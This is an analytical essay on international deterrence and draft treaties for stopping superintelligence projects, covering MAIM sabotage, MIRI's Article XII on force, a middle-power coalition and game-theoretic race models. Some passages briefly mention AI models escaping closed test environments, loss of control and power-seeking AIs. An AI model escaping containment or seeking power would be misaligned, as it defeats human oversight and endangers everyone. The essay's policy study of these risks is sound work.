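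Better information would also help states distinguish a destabilizing project from ordinary services. A datacenter used to answer customers' questions should be safe from attack, even if it is very large. But much of the same hardware can do both jobs, so inspectors who visit in March may learn little about what the chips are doing in June. They would need to monitor how the owner uses the chips over time.

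### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* appeared in September 2025 in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits and that the Center for AI Safety, which he directs, pays for. Khoja also works at the center. Several critics had tested MAIM against the conditions that made nuclear deterrence work and found it wanting. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that this was the wrong test, because the two arrangements operate differently:

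| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state must not do | Launch a nuclear attack | Make a bid for dominance through superintelligence |
| When the others act | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What they hit first | The attacker's country | The AI project |
| What they need | An arsenal that survives the attack, and knowledge of who launched it | Knowledge of the project, and a way to disable it |
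| How long it should last | Indefinitely | Some years, until states can build a more verifiable system |

Under MAIM the saboteur acts first, so MAIM does not depend on retaliation. It also does not require the victim to know who was responsible, because a training run that fails from sabotage has failed whether the saboteur was Russian or Chinese.

This is a good answer to the critics, but the original paper contributed to the confusion. Its conclusion still refers to a "retaliatory response". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, which introduced the paper to a wider audience, said that the dynamic "mirrors" mutual assured destruction, in which states hold back for fear of retaliation. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) likewise describes MAIM as an adaptation of this older logic.

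Dropping retaliation also makes it harder to know when to act. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, so states can wait for it before they respond. Under MAIM, a rival has to judge how dangerous a project will become from whatever its spies can find out. States also have more to lose from restraint. A nuclear power loses little by not attacking its enemies, whereas a state that gives up a recursion may be giving up new medicines and great wealth.

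Hendrycks and Khoja draw a different parallel, with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. This fits the timing of MAIM much better, because the United States acted before Iran had a bomb. But Iran continued its programme for years despite sabotage and threats, so it is a discouraging example of deterrence. Iran was also far weaker than the United States and could not retaliate in kind. When the United States considered acting against China's nuclear programme in the 1960s, it faced a stronger opponent and held back.

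The September essay also changes what MAIM refers to. Hendrycks and Khoja say that superintelligence projects invite conflict with or without MAIM, and that critics have blamed their framework for dangers that come from the race itself. They describe the starting point as a "default regime of unstructured preemption", in which frightened states attack without shared rules. They hope to turn this into MAIM, with agreed escalation ladders, talks about red lines, and inspections. Its minimal form needs no new treaty, while its more stable forms include verification and enforcement. A rival that raced ahead anyway would have to spend money on protection, which would reveal its intentions, though this may not amount to deterrence.

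Rules for sabotage are probably an improvement if states would sabotage one another anyway, as the framework assumes, but otherwise the same rules could make a rare and shocking act look normal.

### Is MAIM already the default?

The original paper is inconsistent about whether MAIM already exists. Its abstract describes MAIM as the present situation, while its executive summary says that states are "already approaching" such a dynamic. The evidence fits the summary's weaker claim better, but may not support even that claim.

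AI projects are almost certainly vulnerable to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja add that intelligence agencies need hardly any excuse to spy on a rival's technology or prepare attacks on it, because that is their job. But states prepare many attacks that they never carry out. For MAIM to be working now, governments would also have to fear a rival's superintelligence enough to attack, and the states building AI would have to be holding back because they expected such an attack.

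Evidence of such fear is beginning to appear. *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) reports that China's state security minister wrote in September 2026 that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. Around the same time, China's internet regulator warned about advanced models escaping from closed test environments. However, a government can worry about hacking and accidents without concluding that a rival is about to dominate it.

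Other writers still treat the fear as a future possibility. In February 2026, *Demonstrating Restraint* said only that foreign governments "might be" extremely concerned about powerful AI, and that the threat of being dominated "may become increasingly salient" if progress continued. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves concede that few people yet regard building a superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect this to change, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Their argument suggests that MAIM could become the default, but implies that it was not the default when they wrote.

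There is even less sign that anybody is holding back. In a Hoover Institution working paper, Ferguson (2026) describes one AI race between companies and another between the two superpowers, and concludes that "the only constraints are financial and physical". The expectation of sabotage should be among those constraints if it were already slowing the leaders. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published in AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold also writes that AI has no equivalent of mutual assured destruction, and presents MAIM as an attempt to fill that gap.

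A defender of the paper could answer that there has been nothing to deter. The trigger is a bid for dominance, and as of March 2026 Schmidt did not think a recursion had begun. This is a fair defence of the forecast, but it leaves the claim about the present unsupported, because nobody has yet had occasion to test whether the deterrent works or even exists.

Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, breaks the forecast into premises and gives a probability for each. The example is an American project that China opposes, although the logic would apply to any pair of rivals:

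- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has a superintelligence: about 70 per cent.
- If so, China will sabotage American AI severely enough to delay it by at least six months: about 60 per cent.
- If both of these hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war: about 60 per cent.

Multiplying them gives

$$0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 \approx 0.25$$

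Delaney puts the chance that MAIM restrains the United States at about one in four, and the chance of serious sabotage, whether or not Washington then gives way, at 42 per cent. One reason for doubt is that many influential people in China seem sceptical that today's kind of AI will ever lead to superintelligence. Another is that attacking another country's civilian datacenters with missiles would be a radical departure for Chinese foreign policy.

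These figures are one person's judgement. Gunitsky warns against a similar illusion of precision in estimates of extinction risk, since an unprecedented event has no track record to calculate odds from. The premises also affect one another, because China is less likely to attack if it expects Washington to fight. Someone who gave each premise 80 per cent would get about 51 per cent overall. But "default" ordinarily means what will happen unless somebody prevents it, and justifying the word would require being quite confident of all three premises.

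### A prediction or a recommendation

Some readers have objected that the paper presents a proposal as though it were inevitable. Summaries from the Center for AI Safety, the authors' organization, contain both a forecast and a proposal. Its newsletter predicts that rivals "would likely threaten or employ preventive sabotage", and a few lines later says that the authors "propose a deterrence regime". A separate page from the center calls the paper a new proposal and includes a quotation saying that "policymakers must put this strategy into action". Delaney also finds both claims in the paper and calls them "descriptive" and "normative" MAIM.

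One can consistently expect mutual sabotage and also want it, but each claim can make the other look stronger than it is. An American official who would refuse to recommend that China sabotage American companies might still accept it as a fact of international life. A Chinese official who reads that any sensible state would sabotage its rivals may become more inclined to do it, so the forecast could come true partly because people had read it.

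American officials who fully expected sabotage could still choose opposite policies. They could put datacenters in remote places and accept inspections, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. Or they could bury the datacenters and threaten severe retaliation against anyone who attacked them, as Delaney suggests for people who would rather see the United States win the race. A 2022 study by Baum and colleagues, discussed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, likewise suggests that threats of retaliation for attacks on essential AI infrastructure could let rival AI powers coexist fairly peacefully. *AI Security Priorities* proposes that Washington commit to specific responses to such attacks, which could undermine MAIM by making sabotage riskier for the saboteur.

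To choose between these policies, one has to compare their results. Delaney considers three outcomes: sabotage leads to a nuclear war, sabotage leads to a negotiated slowdown, or China does nothing and the United States builds a superintelligence alone. Let $w$ be the probability that sabotage leads to nuclear war. Let $p_s$ be the chance that developers learn to make a superintelligence safe if they slow down, and $p_r$ the chance that they do so while racing. Finally, let $S$ be the value of a future that the United States and China share, and $U$ the value of one that the United States dominates. If a nuclear war and an unsafe superintelligence both count as zero, and one ignores everything in between, sabotage is the better prospect when

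$$(1-w)\,p_s S > p_r U$$

Suppose that slowing down would raise the chance of safety from 30 to 60 per cent, and that a shared future would be as good as an American one. Then sabotage is better as long as the risk of nuclear war is below 50 per cent. If slowing down would raise the chance of safety only from 45 to 50 per cent, the risk of war has to be below 10 per cent. Someone who thought the shared future half as good as the American one would have no reason to prefer sabotage even in the first case. People who make these different assumptions could still agree completely about what China will do.

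A confirmed act of sabotage against a rival's AI project would support the forecast, especially if the attacker meant to prevent a superintelligence rather than just to steal secrets. The forecast would also gain support if a government slowed a project down because it feared such an attack. An absence of attacks would prove little by itself, because either successful deterrence or indifference could explain it. It would be much stronger evidence against the forecast if a state openly began a recursion and its rivals knew about it but did not interfere.

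The recommendation would gain support if rivals agreed on an escalation ladder and then got through a crisis without escalating, or if a covert attack led a government to negotiate. It would lose support if the victims of small attacks hid their projects and continued them.

The September essay separates forecast from recommendation more clearly than the original paper does. It predicts that frightened states will attack without rules, and it recommends giving them rules. A reader can accept the forecast and still prefer another remedy, such as a treaty. But Hendrycks and Khoja also have not shown that unstructured attacks on AI projects are the default. They argue from states' means and motives, and from the example of Iran.

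### The authors in 2026

In the March 2026 interview that The Singju Post transcribed, Schmidt said that AI progress was "not stoppable or controllable by any government", which is in some tension with the paper. MAIM doesn't strictly require a government to stop all AI progress, since it could disable one dangerous project while progress continued elsewhere. But the paper predicts that sabotage would delay superintelligence for years, which would be difficult if progress had so many sources that no government could interrupt it.

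A month earlier, at the Munich Security Conference, Schmidt had talked about algorithms that plan battles and control swarms of drones. According to The Sociable, these could deter opponents because opponents would have no idea what was going on. MAIM instead requires each side to see enough of the other's AI to know when to worry. The two ideas can coexist because Schmidt was discussing battlefield weapons, but a military that values secrecy about its weapons may not welcome inspectors elsewhere.

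In June 2025, Meta made Wang its chief AI officer, within a new organization called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Mark Zuckerberg told staff that superintelligence was "coming into sight" and that he would do what it took for Meta to lead, according to a memo obtained by Fortune (2025). The new organization released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). Zuckerberg describes the goal as "personal superintelligence". Meta is a company selling AI to consumers, not a state making a bid for dominance, but that might not reassure a foreign intelligence agency if the lab later automated its research.

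In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns about utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce. He writes that some of those working at AI companies imagine a cosmos filled with blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. If he is right, the threat of a wider war may not deter them, because they already accept that risk. The lower rungs of the ladder could still affect them, since a project disabled by rivals will not produce the future they want.

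## Draft treaties that authorize force

Hendrycks and Khoja wanted frightened states to share some rules for sabotage but did not write them. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky also works, wrote a detailed set as part of a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. Late in the same year, Amadori, Alfour, Behrens and Miotti drafted an agreement under which middle powers, states with influence but no realistic prospect of leading in frontier AI, would try to stop the superpowers themselves.

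Under both drafts, members would normally turn to trade controls and sanctions first, and could use force if these failed.

### Limits on training and chips

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit AIs by what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict this before training one, so their draft treaty limits computation instead. Members would ban new training runs above $10^{24}$ operations. Anyone planning a run between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ would have to submit the code and data beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed $10^{24}$ by mid-2025, and many are free to download. People could keep using these models but could not give them more than $10^{23}$ operations of further training.

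Limits on hardware make the limits on training enforceable. The unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing speed of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Within 120 days, members would have to move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and they can realistically perform about $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ operations per second. They would need a week to reach $10^{22}$ operations. To reach the forbidden level they would need

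$$\frac{10^{24}}{1.6\times10^{16}} \approx 6.3\times10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \approx 2\ \text{years}$$

A hobbyist could finish a small run without supervision, but someone with 16 hidden chips would need two years to finish an illegal one.

The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. After six years at that rate, a run of $10^{24}$ operations would achieve what took about $7 \times 10^{26}$ at the start, more than the largest runs of 2025 used, and the cap on training would have lost most of its purpose.

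An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the coalition by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would track chips, check how their owners use them and propose changes to the limits. Its director could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

A country that followed these rules would also be easier to attack. Scher and colleagues point out that other members could more easily disable chips gathered in known places, and they rely on this for deterrence by denial. Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, they do not ask for datacenters to be far from cities, partly because they expect an attacker could shut one down without much harm to people nearby.

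### What Article XII permits

Article XII authorizes force as *Protective Actions*. It opens by citing the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, though whether the Charter supports such force is a hard legal question. The remaining paragraphs set out who may act, when and how.

**Evidence.** A member may act when it has "credible evidence" that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, is working towards superintelligence in breach of the rules or is about to. The draft does not define credible evidence, and a member does not have to show its evidence to anybody before acting. Under another article, members are to assume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorization is aiming for superintelligence, so a state that discovers an illegal run of $2 \times 10^{24}$ operations need not establish what the run was for. This assumption covers only the training limits. A state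 that found a warehouse of hidden but idle chips would still need some evidence of what the owner meant to do with them.

Under Article XII, force should be a last resort. Members would normally begin with trade restrictions or economic sanctions, restrictions on assets, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, but they may skip these steps in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". MIRI's *Summary* (2026) makes the article sound stricter than it is, saying that it obliges members to refrain from force except in an emergency or after exhausting the alternatives. The article itself requires only that members try some peaceful approach first.

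The measures listed as examples are cyberattacks on AI development, the interception or seizure of chip clusters, military action to disable or destroy AI hardware, and the physical disabling of particular facilities. Members may take other measures, but anything they do must be necessary and proportionate. They must also keep harm to civilians and essential services low "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which leaves commanders plenty of discretion.

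A member may act only to stop the development or deployment of superintelligence. It may not use the danger as a pretext for taking territory or resources, changing a government or pursuing wider military goals. The article rules out permanent occupation but not temporary occupation, for example to guard a site while engineers remove the chips.

The attacker has to explain publicly, at the start or as soon as security permits, what it is trying to prevent, which activities and assets it is targeting, and what would make it stop. It also has to promise to stop when those conditions are met. This would reduce the risk of misunderstanding that worried Hendrycks and colleagues, but security could delay the statement for a long time if the attack is covert sabotage.

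The attack must end without delay if the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has stopped, if the target verifiably gives up or destroys its chips, or if the attacker decides that the threat has passed. At least on paper, the target can therefore end an attack without the attacker's agreement.

In paragraph 8, members agree that a measured Protective Action is neither aggression nor a justification for using force. They also agree not to treat it as a provocation or answer it with reprisals or sanctions. These commitments bind the target too if it belongs to the coalition. For example, if China disabled an American datacenter during an illegal training run, the United States, as a member, would already have promised not to retaliate.

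Few great powers would sign such a promise lightly, and the precedents that Scher and colleagues cite for the article do little to show that any would agree to it. These are the sanctions, sabotage and airstrikes directed at Iran's nuclear programme, and Operation Desert Fox, the 1998 bombing of Iraq after it failed to comply with UN weapons inspections. Neither target had agreed in advance to tolerate an attack. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that precedent can show that a measure is feasible but not that it will work.

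Paragraph 8 protects only attacks that meet the article's other requirements. Members would have to judge whether an attack qualifies before launching it, because the Executive Council reviews each action only afterwards. If the council finds that an attack was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can reprimand the attacker or call for sanctions. Since the council decides by consensus, the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself.

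### Complaints, inspections and withdrawal

Scher and colleagues hope members would settle most suspicions before anyone considered attacking. Under Article XI, any member may complain about another, including about the misuse of Protective Actions. The accused member has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which they modelled the procedure, allows ten days for an explanation.

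If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the complainant can ask the council for a challenge inspection. The host must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision, and in the meantime officials from another member may search people and vehicles leaving the site. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. If the council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, make the offender surrender hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions.

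The deadlines are short so that a worried member will wait for the result, but Article XII does not require it to. Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement can prevent a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. The procedure is also least useful in the most dangerous disputes. If China suspected an American laboratory, the United States could veto the inspection, leaving China with diplomacy and Article XII.

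A member that wanted to withdraw would have to give 12 months' notice and use that time to hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. After leaving, it would still be subject to Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that they left out, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters. The switches might be safer than missiles, but each government would have to trust the other not to use them in an unrelated crisis.

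### An agreement for middle powers

Amadori and colleagues write about countries that can neither win an AI race nor stop one alone. Such a country might ally with a superpower and hope that the winner would respect its sovereignty, a strategy they call the "Vassal's Wager". Even a loyal ally would lose the wager if the superpower lost control of its AI. They conclude that most middle powers would do better to band together and deter everyone, including the superpowers, from building a superintelligence.

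Their agreement takes effect once its signatories account for at least 20 per cent of both the world's economic output and its population. India and the countries of the European Union would together narrowly meet both conditions. The drafters chose thresholds that countries could reach without a superpower but that would still let members put real pressure on one. Before the agreement takes effect, a country can show that it is willing to take part without facing the full consequences of confronting Washington or Beijing.

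The members would adopt a system for verifying that nobody is building a superintelligence, such as MIRI's rules on chips, training and research. They would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside that system, and imports of AI services from them. The agreement would also set a penalty in advance for each red line an outsider might cross. As a country's AI research became more dangerous, the members would tighten export controls, then move to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.

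All the members would impose each penalty together. An outsider would know what to expect, and any retaliation would be spread across the coalition. In extreme cases, the members would regard another country's AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, and could claim a right to use force in self-defense.

The drafters hope that force would never be needed. As more countries joined the treaty, the disadvantages of staying out would grow, and a superpower that joined could leave its rival almost isolated. If that happened early enough, each superpower might prefer joining to racing.

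One online reader doubted that economic pressure would be enough, because American or Chinese leaders would accept enormous costs for a chance of decisive advantage if they thought superintelligence was two to five years away. One of the drafters agreed, and replied that this was why the agreement recognizes a right of self-defence. The drafter thought that, in the worst case, sanctions might slow the superpowers down while the middle powers got more serious about military deterrence. That makes force much more central to the plan than its long list of trade measures suggests.

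The same reader objected that the United States could pressure members one at a time until some left. The drafter conceded that the first version of the proposal did not address this and suggested very heavy penalties for defecting. Such penalties might hold the coalition together, but they would also make governments more reluctant to join. The drafter's better answer was that everything depends on whether leaders truly believe in the danger. It would be hard to buy off a government that expected its state to disappear even if the superpower's AI worked perfectly.

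### One training run under both agreements

Suppose a country outside both agreements has an undeclared datacenter with 20,000 H100-equivalents, and a foreign intelligence service discovers it just as a large training run begins. (Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a datacenter half this size.) At the rate used above, the chips perform about $2 \times 10^{19}$ operations per second. The run would pass $10^{24}$ operations in 14 hours, reach nearly nine times that in five days, and reach $10^{26}$ in about two months.

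Under MIRI's draft, the five-day procedure does not apply to a country that is not a member, because it covers only complaints against members. The Executive Council can ask the country for information or propose an inspection, but the country has not promised to cooperate. Any single member can decide to act under Article XII without a vote, and it can assume that the aim is superintelligence because the training run is over the limit.

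How fast a government may act depends on whether the situation is time-sensitive. Nobody knows how large a training run must be to become dangerous, so a determined government could claim urgency in almost any case. But two months leaves time for sanctions and an ultimatum, and a government that bombed the datacenter in the first week would have trouble explaining why it had not tried them. MIRI describes a gradual sequence of sanctions, then cyberattacks, then the seizure or disabling of hardware.

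If the attack goes ahead, the attacker publishes its reasons, the other members refrain from retaliating, and the council reviews what happened. The target and any allies outside the coalition are free to respond as they like. A coalition member allied with the target would have to choose between honoring that alliance and complying with paragraph 8.

If the country had been a member, the five-day procedure would have applied, and the country could have taken all five days to answer. That is quick for diplomacy, but by then the run on 20,000 chips would have been far over the limit, and the council would only have been starting its work.

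Under the middle-power agreement, the country already faces trade restrictions because it is outside the system. The members would have set the penalty for such a run in advance, so they would mainly have to agree that the run had happened, and then all impose the penalty at once. If the country continued, they would move towards an embargo and economic isolation.

These penalties might discourage the next project, but they would probably come too late for this one. The country already owns its chips, and an embargo would not stop them from running for two months. The members could use force only if they judged the research to be of the most dangerous kind, and an unusually large training run might not qualify. Even then, no member would be obliged to strike, though each could claim the right to.

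The two drafts differ mainly in how many governments have to agree. MIRI's draft would allow a single frightened government to attack within days. The middle-power draft would make it easier for dozens of governments to impose sanctions together, but it depends much more on those governments starting early.

### Objections to MIRI's draft

Some people object that an agreement among some countries would only give the others the lead. Scher and colleagues take this seriously. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that someone else would catch up in perhaps two years if the United States and China both stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere.

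MIRI answers that countries outside the coalition would be short of chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the main processors, and three American and Korean companies dominate the memory market. A coalition that included the United States, China and their close allies could cut off the supply, and other countries' existing chips would wear out or become obsolete. Members would also get access to the coalition's computers and financial help with monitoring.

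This argument is strong for countries that would have to start from nothing, but weaker for a country that already has a large stock of chips, which is why MIRI considers it vital that all such countries join. MIRI also cites North Korea as a good example of how the world can deal with a country that defies its rules. But North Korea got its nuclear weapons, and Scher and colleagues themselves write that sanctions did not stop it.

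One reader complained that the limit of 16 chips is far too low. The reader calculated that such a cluster would need almost 2,000 years to match the largest training runs of the time, which used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, and pointed out that those runs had not caused a catastrophe. The reader suggested a limit of about 64 chips. A member of MIRI's team replied that the relevant comparison is with the banned level of $10^{24}$ operations, which 64 chips could reach in six months. The reader had also allowed for only a tenfold improvement in algorithms over about 50 years, which would take about two years at the recent pace. The case for a higher limit therefore depends on the ban on research working very well.

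Other critics worry that the ban would hold back AI safety research. They would keep building somewhat more capable AIs under strict supervision to help with that research. Scher and colleagues reply that AIs weak enough to be safe may be unable to solve the problem quickly, and that stronger ones may be too dangerous to rely on. The two sides may disagree less than it seems, because the draft lets the Technical Body approve exceptions for safety work, even above $10^{24}$ operations, unless the United States or China vetoes them.

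The draft could also be criticized for being too lenient. It lets the chips survive, so a country that broke away could start a dangerous training run very quickly. If members destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a new project might take ten years or more to start, giving the other members plenty of time to stop it peacefully. Scher and colleagues want to preserve the benefits of existing AI and are optimistic that good monitoring and political will would be enough. One critic reported that similar arrangements often broke down across several wargames. A short warning time makes a breakdown more dangerous because it gives members a reason to strike early.

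There is some disagreement within MIRI about the purpose of threatening force. Scher and colleagues describe Article XII as part of a system that should deter even people who wrongly expect superintelligence to benefit them. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025), published the same month, argues that deterrence cannot solve the problem because too many powerful people are captivated by the idea of winning the race. It says the coalition would instead have to make superintelligence impossible to build, much as wartime alliances set out to defeat an enemy, and cites the example of the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, who suspended their civil war to fight Japan.

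The two views are partly compatible, since somebody who is not afraid of punishment may still give up a project that is bound to fail. But if the essay is right, the coalition should expect to carry out its threat. The comparison with wartime alliances is also limited, as the essay acknowledges, because the danger from superintelligence is much less clear than an invading army such as Japan's, which was already in China when the civil war stopped.

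### Changes since the first version

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied Yudkowsky and Soares's book in September 2025. Its Executive Council would have had the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members, and would have made most decisions by majority vote. Under Article XII, the council would have reported its review of each Protective Action to a conference of all member states. A majority could therefore have condemned an American airstrike over American objections. The November draft removed the conference and left the reviews to the two countries most likely to carry out an attack.

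Scher and colleagues also replaced "shall", the usual sign of an obligation in a treaty, with the plain present tense. For example, the wording that attackers "shall minimize" harm to civilians became that they "minimize" it. They also called the text an "agreement" rather than a "treaty", a change that one drafter described as mostly rhetorical. The rules on evidence, permitted measures and aims hardly changed.

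The limits are unchanged in MIRI's May 2026 summary and in the version that Scher and colleagues published in conference proceedings that July. However, the summary describes the Executive Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" consisting of the United States and China, whereas the original paper said that other powerful states might join it.

The fixed limits have become looser in effect because algorithms have kept improving. If the drafters' estimate of the pace of improvement still holds, a run of $10^{24}$ operations in late 2026 achieves roughly what took $4 \times 10^{24}$ in mid-2025. That is about as much computation as went into DeepSeek-R1, a model the limit would have ruled out when the drafters set it.

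## Restraint without threats, and what governments have chosen

The draft treaties still depend on force, though only as a last resort. Some researchers who worry just as much about a race would rather not threaten rivals' projects, or doubt that threats would help. They argue that racing isn't worth the risk even for the likely winner, so states may have selfish reasons to hold back.

### The case against racing

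People who want their country to race usually see the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts from this game and revises its payoffs. Two states each choose whether to race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every cognitive task. The table gives one state's payoffs.

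| | Both refrain | It races alone | Both race | It refrains alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After counting the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The value of a mutual race falls from 2 to 1 because it makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. Even if developers build an AI that does what its owner wants, the owner could misuse it, a frightened rival could start a war, and competition could push people to hand more and more decisions to machines. A race also undermines the safety research that is supposed to make it acceptable, because discovering that a model is dangerous helps little if competition keeps developers from stopping.

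Racing alone falls from 4 to 3 because the leader may never get far enough ahead to dominate. Rivals can steal its models or sabotage its projects, and it may need to be many generations of AI ahead.

The payoff for mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5 because cooperating states could, for example, share safety research and agree on testing. The game is now a stag hunt, in which both sides do best by cooperating, but a side that expects the other to defect should defect too.

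The last revision does most of the work. On the numbers in the third row, a state still has no reason to refrain, since it does equally well by racing if its rival refrains and better by racing if its rival races. On the numbers in the fourth row, a state that gives its rival a probability $p$ of refraining should refrain when

$$5p > 3p + (1-p)$$

that is, when $p$ is above one third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mean the numbers only to rank the outcomes, so nobody should take the one third as an estimate. But it does show how much their conclusion depends on states cooperating well enough to earn the 5.

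They don't rule out sabotage. They think that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction might buy time for cooperation, and that it would deserve serious thought if a catastrophe or a rival's takeover seemed imminent. But they worry that it could lead to escalation and would damage the relations that cooperation depends on. It might also encourage states to build AIs that seek power over their rivals, which could make those AIs more dangerous to everybody. And it would probably be temporary, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do without huge datacenters. They acknowledge that the same progress would make an agreement harder to monitor. They conclude that states should pursue cooperation in any case, and leave open whether they should also pursue deterrence.

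### When a pause is in a state's own interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) try to work out how bad losing control would have to be for a selfish state to choose to pause. Their co-authors include Dung and two people who work at the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it.

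The players are again two states, each of which races or pauses. A state that races is more likely to get there first, but if it does, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control, with ruinous results for both. A state that pauses takes no such risk. Winning safely is worth 1, losing to a safe winner is worth $1-W$, and losing control costs both sides $C$. If $W$ is 1, the winner takes everything. A state should pause alongside a pausing rival when

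$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\left(1-e^{-(1-s)/\sigma}\right)q-1$$

Here $s$ is the chance that a racer keeps control (0.85), $\sigma$ measures uncertainty about what it takes to build a superintelligence, and $q$ is the chance that the rival wins if both adopt the same policy. A similar formula gives the cost at which a state should pause even though its rival is racing.

With $W=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$, two equally capable states face one of three situations, and a fourth can arise when one state is ahead:

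- **Preemption.** If $C$ is below about 1.6, both race.
- **Trust.** If $C$ is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it expects the other to. This is the stag hunt again.
- **Safe Harmony.** If $C$ is above about 8.9, both pause whatever they expect.
- **Subversion.** Suppose one state has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both adopt the same policy. If $C$ is between about 1.4 and 3.6, this leader pauses and the laggard races, because racing is the laggard's best chance of overtaking.

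Cutting the winner's advantage by 30 per cent, or doubling the uncertainty, lowers the threshold between Preemption and Trust from 1.6 to about 0.8. States therefore have more reason to pause if they expect to share in the benefits of a rival's success, or if they doubt they can win.

A "moratorium" in this model is much milder than the ban Yudkowsky wants. After both states have paused, one still builds a superintelligence, with no risk. A government that doubted that a pause would make AI safe would have less reason to accept one.

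In practice, restraint depends on how bad governments believe a loss of control would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that this estimate is rising. They cite the 2023 open letter, which gathered more than 30,000 signatures, the declaration on catastrophic AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that November, and the government safety institutes that followed. They also cite a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This is decent evidence of concern, but most of the government action dates from 2023 and 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office, and signing a declaration is much easier than stopping development.

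### Promising not to abuse a lead

A state that intends to keep developing superintelligence could try to convince its rivals that it won't use its AI against them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest model this as a signalling game between State A, which is about to gain a decisive advantage, and State B, its rival. State A is either restrained or aggressive, and State B does not know which.

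1. State A sends a signal by accepting a cost $m$.
2. State B decides whether to start a preventive war, which would cost each side $c$.
3. If there is no war, State A gets its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Exploitation would cost State B $V_B$, which is more than the war would have cost. An aggressive State A would gain $V_D$.

Signals that cost State A the same whatever it does later, such as money already spent, do not help State B judge whether State A is restrained or aggressive. An aggressive State A would pay for them too, because it has even more reason than a restrained one to avoid the war.

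A penalty that State A suffers only if it breaks its word can work, but only if $m$ is at least $V_D$, meaning that an aggressive state would lose at least as much from the penalty as it could gain by dominating its rival. A damaged reputation is unlikely to be enough. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country able to seize or destroy them, and use them remotely. They also consider weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. More conventional measures include giving Congress a firmer say over first strikes and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how American AIs should behave. Patell and Guest admit that the stronger measures are speculative and politically unlikely.

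There is a further problem, because governments change. If a restrained State A has a probability $p$ of turning aggressive before it gets its advantage, State B should hold back only when

$$p \le \frac{c}{V_B}$$

If domination would be five times as bad for State B as war, a 21 per cent chance of a change of heart is enough to make it attack.

Real governments are much less certain about the danger than State B, which makes war easier to avoid. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would be the one to get it, and a 40 per cent chance that Washington would then use it to crush China. The combined chance is 10 per cent, half the 20 per cent that would justify war in the example. American signals would only have to keep Beijing's estimate below that threshold.

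Patell and Guest claim only that this strategy deserves comparison with the others, not that it is the best. It has one large gap as an alternative to sabotage, because it addresses a rival's fear of being dominated but not the fear that the United States will lose control of its AI. A promise that the United States will use its AI kindly would not reassure a rival that expects it to lose control.

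### Sharing what makes AI safe

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, address loss of control more directly, though without a formal model. They consider whether the United States should race China to build superintelligence. If it does, China might win, the race might start a war, or humanity might lose control of the superintelligence. They think the United States should avoid provoking a race and should work on safety, with China if possible and alone if not.

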